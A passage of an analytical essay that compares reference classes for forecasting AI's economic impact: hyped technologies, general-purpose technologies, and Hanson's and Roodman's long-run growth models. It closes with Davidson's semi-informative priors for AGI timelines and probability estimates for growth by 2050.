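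After conversion, most of these figures fall in band B and the lowest fall in band A. The historical forecasts agree with many of the task-based ones, which is some evidence for band B because the two methods share few assumptions. The agreement is weaker evidence against growth beyond band B. The task-based formula multiplies savings on today's tasks by their share of today's economy, so it could hardly produce growth of 30% a year, however capable AI became.

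### The case for slow change

The economist Robin Hanson predicts that AI will take decades to have a big effect on the economy, and he thinks people can predict this without knowing the technical details. In the post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, he recalls the late 1990s, when enthusiasts claimed that the internet had overturned the old economic rules. Economists replied that steam, electricity and personal computers had all taken decades, because companies had to reorganise to benefit from them. Hanson thinks those economists were basically right. He counts four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose and fell roughly together. The first three peaked around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expected the fourth to peak soon. Hanson was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and says he believed the hype of that boom.

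Hanson expects AI to transform the economy eventually, and suggests watching economic growth and the share of people in the workforce for early signs. His forecast is almost a pure outside view, based on the record of the earlier technologies he groups with AI. This helps protect the forecast from excitement about the latest model, but his argument would also be the same if AI had some feature that no earlier technology shared.

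In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist, examine the causes of the delay by separating stages that forecasters often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy, which also requires organisations, laws and habits to change.

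Each stage has its own speed limit. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But cars can hurt people, so companies could expand testing only gradually, and the process took more than two decades. Once a good product exists, organisations still have to learn to use it, much as factory owners did with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if its methods improve arbitrarily fast.

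"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. He also described a last and slowest stage, adaptation, in which work is reorganised. He thinks this stage takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

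They held to this view after another year and a half of rapid progress in AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as a "transformative general-purpose technology". They still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress does. They also criticise people who stop at that conclusion, and ask how institutions could remove the bottlenecks, for example by speeding up drug trials.

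The argument concerns what happens after invention, so no laboratory achievement counts directly against it. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. The best evidence against it would be productivity rising sooner than they expect. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself by automating AI research, though they think outside obstacles would still limit such a system.

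### Whether the internet shortens the wait

Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at MIT, accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology but expects it to take effect faster than earlier ones. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, he calls the speed of its spread a big difference between generative AI and its predecessors. The reasons Hanson quotes are that AI reaches users over the internet and that they can operate it in ordinary language. Nobody has to build power stations or wire up a factory first.

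Hanson replies that companies need much more than access and easy instructions to make money with AI, and that many have found it hard. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with the phrase "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Comparisons with older technologies can also mislead. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three, but computers were expensive and the 40% includes occasional users.

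Some of their evidence now looks weaker. In 2025 they took the year ChatGPT needed to grow from 100 million to 200 million users as a sign that it had run out of curious early adopters, but OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, still finds nothing unusual in how people take up AI. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) writes that early adopters show what is possible while most others wait until a tool is plainly useful, and that AI is now plainly useful for historical research.

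Factories were slow to adopt electricity partly because they had to wait for equipment, including wiring and small motors, and partly because they had to redesign their layouts and retrain workers. For AI, the internet removes most of the wait for equipment but does much less to speed up redesign and retraining. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Offices may also be easier to rearrange than factories, because there is no shaft to remove and often no building to replace. Hospitals and courts, where rules and safety limit the speed of change, may change no faster than before.

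Computing paid off faster than steam, and Kishtainy suggests that AI's effects might also be felt sooner than those of earlier technologies. A reasonable guess is a lag of 15 to 30 years from 2022, which would put the main gains between the late 2030s and the early 2050s. Someone who counts from the 1990s, as Aghion and Bunel do, should already expect them.

### How far to trust the class

Economists usually recognise a general-purpose technology after it has changed the economy, so this class leaves out failures, much as histories of hyped technologies do. The class's record therefore applies to AI only if AI is one of the successes.

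Lists of general-purpose technologies also vary. The National Science Board includes the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering alongside steam engines and the internet. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar count 24 in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Their list includes technologies that changed human life over thousands of years and at least one that had had little effect when they chose it. Most of the 24 predate national accounts, so a longer list adds very little to what we know about yearly growth.

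The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that economic history needs the category of general-purpose technology at all, and some of the evidence on growth supports this doubt. Krugman argues that electricity gets too much attention as a precedent for AI. The great productivity boom after the Second World War happened without radical new technologies, and the boom from computers, a general-purpose technology, faded disappointingly early.

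AI may also differ from earlier general-purpose technologies, which destroyed some jobs but created new tasks for people. Trajtenberg's 2017 paper reports a common view among economists that AI might be able to do most of the new tasks as well. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that slow effects don't show that a technology is like earlier ones. The objection is fair, since farming spread over thousands of years and still changed how nearly everyone lived.

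A forecaster who accepts the class anyway can get a rough probability from the three measured cases. Electricity and computers reached band B, while steam fell just short. If we add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as with the four great booms, a new technology in the class has a three in five chance of reaching band B. The task-based estimates support a slightly higher figure, so 60% to 70% seems reasonable over the next 30 or 40 years, with nearly all the remaining probability in band A. Over the next ten years band A is more likely, because none of the three technologies had much effect on productivity in its first two decades.

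On these figures, band C gets almost nothing. Crafts, however, thinks that rapid productivity growth mattered less to the Industrial Revolution than the "invention of a new method of invention", which made technology advance faster for generations afterwards. AI might do the same by making research more productive, and Crafts suggests that it could become the basis of a fourth industrial revolution. If so, the small figure for steam leaves out the part of that history most relevant to AI.

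## AI as the start of a faster growth mode

World output took about 900 years to double in the farming era, while its latest doubling took 19 years. Forecasters who compare AI with the arrival of farming or industry are thinking of speed-ups of this size, which are far larger than the 0.2 percentage points a year that steam added to growth.

The best-known model of these speed-ups comes from Robin Hanson, who also expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides two million years of world output into eras of steady growth and estimates when the next era might begin. Hanson revised the paper several times and the numbers changed, so the figures here come from the May 2000 revision unless another date is given.

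### Two million years of output

Earlier researchers had modelled population over very long periods. According to Roodman's Coefficient Giving essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Hanson was the first to model economic output this way. He took most of his figures from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated ancient output from population, and replaced De Long's oldest population figures with newer ones. This gave him 54 data points from two million BC to the end of the twentieth century.

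Hanson then looked for a few eras, each with its own steady growth rate, that together reproduce the data. His preferred version has three eras.

| Era | Output doubled every | Became the larger part of the economy | Growth it added | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 480-fold | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 190-fold | About 250 times |
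| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | Over 590-fold so far | About 145 times |

The growth column compares output at the end of each era with what the earlier eras alone would have produced. There was no economy before hunting, so Hanson uses the evolution of animal brains as the stage before it. The size of the largest brains doubled about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy grew about 150 times faster. He acknowledges that brain size and output are not directly comparable.

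The entries for industry look wrong at first, since the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years and factories mattered long before 2020. They make sense only with the formula that joins the eras:

output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

Here "old" and "new" are the amounts each era's growth would produce by itself, and a sets how abruptly the new era takes over from the old. If a is 1, output is their sum. If a is large, output is close to the larger amount, so the switch is sudden. If a is near zero, the two eras boost each other and the change is slow. The growth rate at any moment is an average of the two eras' rates, weighted by old^a and new^a.

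Hanson's best fit has a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, where a higher a means a sharper change. He explains the sharp change to farming by competition, because hunters and farmers needed the same land and workers. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farmers better tools. In his fit, the change to industry was so slow that it reached its midpoint only in 2020, when growth should have been about half its final rate. The doubling time of about 15 years that Hanson saw in the late twentieth century was therefore a stage in the transition to a doubling time of 6.3 years.

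The three-era curve misses the data by 1.7% on average. Hanson also tried adding up four eras without a special formula to join them, which misses by 1.8%. The extra era starts in 1730 and doubles every 58 years, and Hanson suspects that it only stands in for a slow transition. The best single curve that accelerates continuously misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favours the eras, because each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable numbers and the single curve has about three.

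### The era after industry

Hanson forecasts the next era's speed by assuming that the next speed-up will be about as large as the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives a doubling time of 2.3, 2.1 or 1.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow several million-fold in a year if nothing stopped it. Economists who study large effects from AI usually consider far slower growth. In the fastest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), labelled "extreme", growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, a rate that would double output in about five years.

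The four-era version predicts a smaller jump in growth because it splits the industrial speed-up into two steps. It gives doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The first three count as explosive growth (band C). A four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, which falls in the gap between bands B and C.

For the date, Hanson assumes that the industrial era will last for about as many doublings as earlier eras did, but there are several ways to count. If he counts doublings of total output, the next era should have started in 1976 or 1996. If he counts doublings of the industrial part alone, starting in 2020, the sums come out later:

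- As many doublings as farming: 7.6 × 6.3 years, or about 2067.
- As many as hunting: 8.9 × 6.3 years, or about 2075.
- As many as brain growth: 16 × 6.3 years, or about 2120.

The four-era version adds the dates 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Hanson doesn't say how likely each date is, and a probability for any given year would need further assumptions.

The transition might come with little warning. In a scenario Hanson sketched, it first shows up in 2041, when growth is 6% higher than its usual rate (4.24% instead of 4%, for example). By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

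Hanson's forecast has also changed over time. He has predicted a huge speed-up for 25 years, but the expected wait has grown from decades to centuries. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a 1998 mailing-list announcement, he expected the transition "within the next 50 years or so" and a doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 revision allowed a century for the transition and gave a doubling time of perhaps two weeks. The abstract of a later version, also titled *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, gives a doubling time of days, but Hanson says the data only "weakly" suggest it. In *AI Risk Again*, a March 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expected the transition in the next few centuries and a doubling time of a few months or less.

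### Checking the model against the past

Hanson tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900 and predicting the next hundred years. The four-era version predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. The three-era version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. It got the industrial era's doubling time right, at 6.4 years, but put the midpoint of the transition around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than timing.

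By 1900 the industrial era was well under way, so this test shows only how well the model continues an era that has begun. Predicting a new era is harder. Suppose a forecaster in 1700 had known Hanson's doubling times for brains, hunting and farming. Applying either of the two earlier speed-ups to farming's doubling time of 909 years would have given 3.7 or 6.0 years, quite close to the industrial era's 6.3. But assuming that farming would last as many doublings as hunting would have put the start of the new era around AD 3200, more than a thousand years too late.

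The years after 2000 provide another test. Hanson's published numbers imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but on Roodman's figures it only doubled. Unlike Roodman's series, De Long's includes an allowance for the growing quality and variety of goods. A similar allowance would raise Roodman's figure to perhaps 2.3-fold, still well short of 2.7-fold.

This is a problem for the model because it predicts that growth in the industrial era will speed up to almost 12% a year even without AI, and there is little sign of that. But if industry's true doubling time is 19 years, the same speed-ups would still give a doubling time of four to seven weeks in the next era.

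### Why AI might be the cause

Hanson argues that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have sounded as absurd beforehand as a doubling time of a few weeks does now. On De Long's figures, output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century, which would have taken about 4,700 years at the farming era's pace. Someone in 1700 who knew the whole history of farming would have seen no growth that fast. They could have rejected a forecast of it for the same reasons people now reject Hanson's, since growth had always been slow and nobody could say what would speed it up so much.

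This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the forecast for sounding ridiculous, but it is not evidence that the forecast is right, because most forecasts that sound ridiculous turn out to be wrong.

In Hanson's model, a new era begins as a small sector that grows quickly inside a slow economy until it makes up most of that economy. He thinks science may have been that sector last time. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. In 2000 he pointed out that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades. But he warned that fast-growing sectors nearly always slow down once the rest of the economy limits them, and we can't use the model to identify the exceptions in advance.

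Hanson gives a more specific reason for singling out AI in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, his reply to a magazine's questions from about 2023. He says a typical factory already produces goods worth as much as the factory cost within a few months. Factories cannot make the people who run them, but they could make machines that do the same work. In *AI Risk Again*, he calls an economy dominated by AI the most likely cause of the next transition, though the AI might take the form of simulated human brains.

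Hanson has also made a slower forecast with a more conventional model of machine intelligence. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* quotes its result as growth of 45% a year, with output doubling every 18 months. That is still explosive, but far slower than doubling every few weeks.

### How Hanson can expect both a bust and a boom

Hanson thinks the present enthusiasm for AI will probably end in disappointment in the next few years, as earlier waves did. He also thinks AI will probably cause the fastest growth in history once machines can do nearly all human work.

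According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. In the magazine reply, his median date was about 2150, and he was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come within thirty years. Once it came, and cost no more than human workers, he expected the world to change more in five years than in the previous three hundred.

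He therefore compares AI with earlier cycles of enthusiasm for automation when forecasting the next few years, and with farming and industry when forecasting the next few centuries.

This position is weakest in its date for human-level AI. In the magazine reply, Hanson based that date partly on how little AI earned compared with human workers, ordinary machines and other computers, and on how slowly its share was rising. AI companies' revenue has since grown very quickly, so by his own measure the date should probably be earlier.

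In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, and their near-term forecast is compatible with Hanson's forecast for 2075.

### Separate eras or one long acceleration

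Hanson's method requires distinct transitions, since he uses the gaps between them and the size of each jump. Roodman's model has no transitions. In it, the growth rate simply rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × output^B

Roodman's model also includes depreciation and random shocks. His preferred estimate of B, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. These times add up to a finite total, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman's median date is 2047. Other choices of data gave dates between 2041 and 2060.

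Roodman thinks a projection of infinite output shows that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter, such as limits on energy and natural resources. He also takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

If this view is right, the rise of farming and the rise of industry were small deviations from a single line on Roodman's graph, and a forecaster can't count them as separate events. AI would matter because it could restore an old feedback loop, in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Growth modes would no longer work as a reference class, but very fast growth would still be possible.

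Curves of this kind have a poor record of predicting dates. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day passed a few weeks ago, with population growing at about 1% a year or less. Roodman's curve is too low for the nineteenth century and too high for the decades since 1960. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. If Roodman's curve starts from the actual growth of 2000 to 2019, and we ignore random shocks, it reaches infinity around 2070 instead of 2047.

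Both of these misses fit Hanson's view quite well, since he would expect a jump followed by steady growth. But theory supports Roodman's view. When people, capital and technology all depend on output, output in standard growth models tends to accelerate or collapse. These models produce steady growth only when an economist assumes that something, such as population, grows at a fixed rate. Hanson's eras don't come from a theory of this kind.

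Archaeology hasn't settled whether growth came in separate eras or accelerated smoothly. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson argued that his model rules out a revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago, which many researchers had proposed. He welcomed evidence that stone-tipped spears were 200,000 years older than people had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already had features of much later villages. But slow beginnings fit a smooth acceleration at least as well as separate eras. Roodman, by contrast, leaves out data from before 10,000 BC partly because he thinks the arrival of language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago changed how technology grew.

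The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early data are good enough to show a smooth acceleration. Estimates for the centuries before the Industrial Revolution are so rough that they are consistent with both a long acceleration and fairly flat growth followed by a sudden jump. He thinks growth within each era may have been too irregular for any simple curve to fit.

Holden Karnofsky discusses Garfinkel's criticism in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. His best guess is that the data, though ambiguous, fit a smooth acceleration reasonably well. But he thinks another great acceleration this century is plausible whether past growth accelerated smoothly or came in separate eras, because growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it. He concedes that separate eras would make the case somewhat weaker, since there would be no strong reason to expect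 them to follow a regular pattern. Hanson's extrapolation would then be only a reasonable guess about what happens if they do.

### The evidence from two or three cases

The earliest population figures in Hanson's model are very uncertain. He replaced De Long's, which he called "forty year old speculations", with newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million between one million and 500,000 BC.

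Roodman questions both figures. The ten thousand comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of living people, so it may omit many people who have no living descendants. The half million comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss and seems to contain an arithmetic error. Weiss multiplied a population density by an inhabited area, but the numbers in the paper multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily said he supposed the paper contained an error.

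A figure of 9.65 million would be a serious problem for the model. Roodman's data imply only about four million people in 10,000 BC, so hunters would have had no long-run growth for hundreds of thousands of years. The older speculations fit Hanson's model better. In them, population rises from 125,000 in one million BC to 3.34 million in 25,000 BC, doubling about every 206,000 years, which is close to Hanson's 224,000. But nobody can be confident in either set of figures. If the hunting economy had started growing only 200,000 years ago and had grown by the same total amount, its doubling time would be about 22,000 years. Farming would then have been only 25 times faster, and the same speed-up today would give a doubling time of three months instead of two weeks.

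Later figures are better but still rough. Roodman uses uncertainty ranges of plus or minus 25% for population in 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. An average miss of 1.7% is therefore a much closer fit than the data justify. Many historians also copied or adjusted each other's estimates, so agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it seems.

Even if the numbers were exact, there would be only three of them. A commenter in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that the uncertainty in forecasting a fourth value from three "ought to be massive". Hanson measures each speed-up by how many times the doubling time halved, which was 7.3 for hunting, 7.9 for farming and 7.2 for industry. The usual formula for predicting one more value from a normal distribution gives a 95% range of 5.6 to 9.3 halvings. That puts the next doubling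 time between three and a half days and seven weeks, a surprisingly narrow range.

The narrow range depends on including brain evolution. With only the two transitions between human economies, the same formula gives a next doubling time anywhere from under two hours to about seven years. The industrial era's doubling time is 6.3 years, so this range includes the possibility of no speed-up. The two economic transitions alone cannot support a forecast that the economy will double in weeks, and it is hard to see why the evolution of animal brains would help predict economic growth.

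Hanson has answered complaints like these in several places. When a commenter on Overcoming Bias accused him of cherry-picking coincidences, he replied that he was reporting all the big correlations he could see. That is fair, since he didn't choose farming and industry from a long list of transitions. But he still had to choose what to measure, and his own candidate dates depend heavily on whether he counts doublings of total output or of one part of it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes an exchange in which a critic calls the historical trends arbitrary, and the reply is that the critic offers "no other basis" for an estimate. The lack of an alternative justifies using two cases, but not trusting an estimate based on them to within a few weeks.

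A more modest argument, which *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* from Coefficient Giving calls the ignorance perspective, relies on neither model. We may not know why growth sped up in the past or why it has been roughly steady since 1900, but it did speed up a great deal, and about 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another increase. This gives a forecaster a reason to put some probability on band C, but it doesn't provide a date or a speed.

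The pattern of past growth modes also doesn't show what would cause the next increase in growth. Hanson suggests that each new way of growing became possible only when the economy was large, dense or advanced enough. Perhaps a larger economy also has more chances to discover one. That would explain why eras lasted for similar numbers of doublings, but it doesn't identify the technology. A forecaster in 1700 who accepted both the pattern and this explanation would have had no reason to bet on factories. Someone who bets on AI today has to add an argument about AI itself, such as Hanson's claim that machines will be able to replace the people who run the factories.

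## The three forecasts side by side

The three comparisons give very different forecasts for the same date. The table puts them together for 2050, which is 24 years away.

| | Hyped technology | General-purpose technology | Growth-mode transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 58 innovations | 3 with measured gains | 2 |
| Chance of band A | 90% | 45% | No forecast |
| Chance of band B | 10% | 55% | No forecast |
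| Chance of band C | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.5% to 17% |
| Typical timing | Boom and bust within three to seven years | Main gains 15 to 30 years after arrival | Next transition between 2032 and 2162 |

The figures for hyped technologies are based on the assumption that about six of the 58 innovations in Goldfarb and Kirsch's main sample had a big enough effect to reach band B. Those for general-purpose technologies start from a 65% chance of reaching band B in the next 30 or 40 years. They also assume that the main gains are equally likely to begin at any point between 2037 and 2052. Since 13 of those 15 years fall before 2050, the chance of reaching band B by then is 65% × 13/15, or about 55%. The last column gives the dates Hanson derived from his two models, except for three that have already passed.

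Unlike the others, the growth-mode column gives the chance that the world economy will switch to a faster mode for any reason. It has no figures for bands A and B because past transitions don't help us choose between them. Its range is very wide, even though everyone who calculates it starts from the same two events.

### Choosing what to count

To turn two transitions into a probability, a forecaster has to decide what to divide them by. If a transition has a chance r of happening in each unit, and n units will pass before 2050, the chance of at least one is:

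chance = 1 − (1 − r)^n

The obvious unit is a year. Two transitions in about 10,000 years means a chance of 1 in 5,000 each year, or about 0.5% over 24 years. But the forecaster also chooses the starting point. Starting with Hanson's first hunters, two million years ago, lowers the chance over 24 years to about 0.002%.

Another possible unit is a doubling of world output. In Hanson's model, output doubled 8.9 times because of hunting and 7.6 times because of farming, so a transition came after a little over eight doublings on average. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, it will double about once by 2050, which gives a 1 in 8.25 chance, or 12%, of a new transition by then. But this ignores the present era, which by Hanson's count has already lasted more than nine doublings without a new transition. Including it gives two transitions in about 26 doublings, or one in 13, which lowers the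 chance to 8%.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, counted technological progress instead. His *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) assumes that two transformative events have happened and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's progress, so ancient years count for very little. When he measured progress by the growth of French income per person, the 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 contained only as much progress as 139 modern years. From the two events, he estimated a chance of at most 1 in 130 a year, the same as two events in 260 modern years. Over 24 years that gives 1 − (129/130)^24, or 17%. For AI this is an upper limit, because other things could also cause a transition.

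| Unit | Past rate of transitions | Units by 2050 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2 in 10,000 | 24 | 0.5% |
| Doubling of world output, present era included | 1 in 13 | About 1 | 8% |
| Doubling of world output, past eras only | 1 in 8.25 | About 1 | 12% |
| Year of progress at the modern pace | At most 1 in 130 | 24 | Up to 17% |

The highest answer is about 35 times the lowest, and there are good reasons to distrust the lowest. A year in 8000 BC had far fewer people and inventions than a year now, so it offered fewer chances for anything to change. On Hanson's dates, hunting also lasted about two million years and farming only about 7,000, yet they had similar numbers of doublings. That favours counting doublings, although the similarity depends on very doubtful figures for prehistoric population.

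The higher answers all assume that growth or progress makes a transition more likely, which is plausible, but two transitions are too few to test it. A transition might instead need a particular discovery, which a richer world gets no closer to making by producing more of the same things. A forecaster who is unsure which unit is right might settle on something like 5% to 10%, but that range would depend on a judgment about the units that the historical record doesn't supply.

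### A class defined by its result

People can tell early on that a technology is hyped, and often within a few decades that it is general-purpose. But nobody can tell that a technology has started a faster growth mode until growth has sped up. Someone who puts AI in that class is therefore assuming the explosive growth that the class is supposed to help predict.

Much of the vocabulary of AI forecasting has the same problem. As LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains, terms such as "superintelligent AI" describe what a system can do, while "transformative AI" describes its effect on the world. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone looked at four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Even with a perfectly clear definition based on effects, we couldn't say whether AI belonged in the class until we had seen its effect.

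A fairer test is to count how many of the technologies that looked general-purpose at the time went on to bring a transition. It is easy to overestimate this number because the periods that brought electricity and computers are often called the second and third industrial revolutions. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found that human well-being and empowerment changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the second or third. They also changed more after the first than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

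The list of 24 general-purpose technologies by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar allows a rough calculation. The world has had two transitions, so if one technology on the list brought about each of them, the share is 2 in 24, or about 8%. The answer changes with how we hand out the credit:

- The list has separate entries for domesticating plants and domesticating animals, and for the steam engine and the factory system. If all four deserve credit, the share is 17%.
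- If Crafts is right that the Industrial Revolution mattered mainly because people found a new way of inventing things, perhaps no single technology started it. Then only farming counts, and the share is 4%.

Even if we accept 2 in 24, a sample that small is consistent with a true share anywhere from 1% to 27%. The list also probably makes transitions look too common, because most of the entries were chosen with hindsight. In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to change almost everything, and a list made then would probably have included it. Adding technologies that looked general-purpose but disappointed would push the share below 8%.

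AI was a hyped technology before anyone could say whether it was general-purpose, so we can go back a step further:

chance of a transition = share of hyped technologies that become general-purpose × share of general-purpose technologies that bring a transition

This assumes that only general-purpose technologies bring transitions, which seems safe. The result depends mostly on which hyped technologies we compare AI with.

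| Starting point | Chance of being general-purpose | Chance of a transition |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 58 innovations | 9% to 17% | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| A technology at the centre of a great boom | 67% | 6% |
| A technology already known to be general-purpose | 100% | 8% |

The first row assumes that between five and ten of the 58 innovations became general-purpose. The second uses the four booms that Goldfarb and Kirsch treat as era-defining. Railways, electronics and the internet became general-purpose, and radio arguably did not. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to these gives four in six. AI already meets the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology fairly well, so a figure of 6% to 8%, near the bottom of the table, seems best.

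This calculation avoids assuming the answer, but it only estimates the chance that a transition will ever happen. Farming and steam both took much longer than 24 years to change the economy, so the chance of a transition by 2050 must be lower, perhaps by half or more. That gives AI roughly a 3% or 4% chance of bringing explosive growth by 2050, which is much less than Davidson's ceiling but several times more than the estimate from counting years.

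### Davidson's four classes

Davidson's ceiling was one part of a much larger attempt to forecast AI from reference classes. He was forecasting when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), not how fast the economy would grow. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. AGI might not cause explosive growth, but most people who expect explosive growth from AI expect it to come from something like AGI.

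He asked readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Every year this person learns how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing power they use and whether they have built AGI, but nothing about how their systems work. He then asked what chance this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

The simplest answer treats each year as an attempt to build AGI with the same unknown chance of success. It uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 64 failed years, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson rejected it because ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast.

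He replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance, 1 in N. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is:

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. When v is low, failures quickly lower the chance. Davidson mostly used v = 1, which simplifies the chance of success at some point in the next m years to m / (N + n + m − 1). The result depends mostly on N. For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, the chance is 8.9% if N is 100, 4.2% (16/379) if N is 300, and 1.5% if N is 1,000.

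Davidson used four reference classes to estimate N. For each, he bounded or estimated the chance of success in the first year, then judged how informative the class was about AGI.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
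| Technological development that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technology that a serious field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjecture | About 1/170 | Least informative |

**Ambitious technologies.** Davidson's supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists successes such as the path from the first sustained flight to the Moon landing, which took less than 70 years. The listed successes took 78 years on average, which would suggest a chance of success in the first year between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. But the list leaves out projects that failed, and AGI may be harder than anything on it. To account for the failures alone, Davidson cut the estimate to a third. His conservative figure of 1 in 300 implies a 25% chance that researchers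 build AGI in their first hundred years of trying.

**Transformative developments.** This class includes farming and industry. Davidson thought its record could put limits on the probability of AGI but not supply an estimate, and he warned that the class might contain no event as big as AGI would be.

**Technologies under development in 2020.** This class is a check on the method. Davidson supposed that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. If the method gave each a high chance of success, it would predict several revolutions in a decade, which hardly anyone would believe. He assumed that the expected number arriving within ten years was less than 0.5, and set the limit accordingly.

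**Mathematical conjectures.** The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of work. Davidson considered this his best data but also the least relevant, because he doubted that building AGI was much like proving a theorem.

He did not find it useful to combine the four classes with a precise formula. He chose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central figure, and encouraged readers to use their own numbers. Reviewers suggested other classes, including "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, flying to the Moon and turning lead into gold cheaply. Of these three, people have achieved only flying to the Moon.

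Davidson's estimate also depended on what he counted as an attempt. With calendar years as attempts, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. It was 8% when he counted each 1% increase in the total work that AI researchers had ever done, and 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. The last two estimates were higher because research and computing power were growing quickly, so many more attempts would fit in before 2036. He gave the three units equal weight and set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible.

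The final result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Choices he considered extreme but reasonable moved the 2036 figure down to 1% or up to 18%. For the low figure, he set N at 1,000 and ignored computing power. For the high figure, he set N at 100 and put most of the weight on counting from about 2000, when computers comparable to a human brain first became affordable, so earlier decades of failure hardly mattered.

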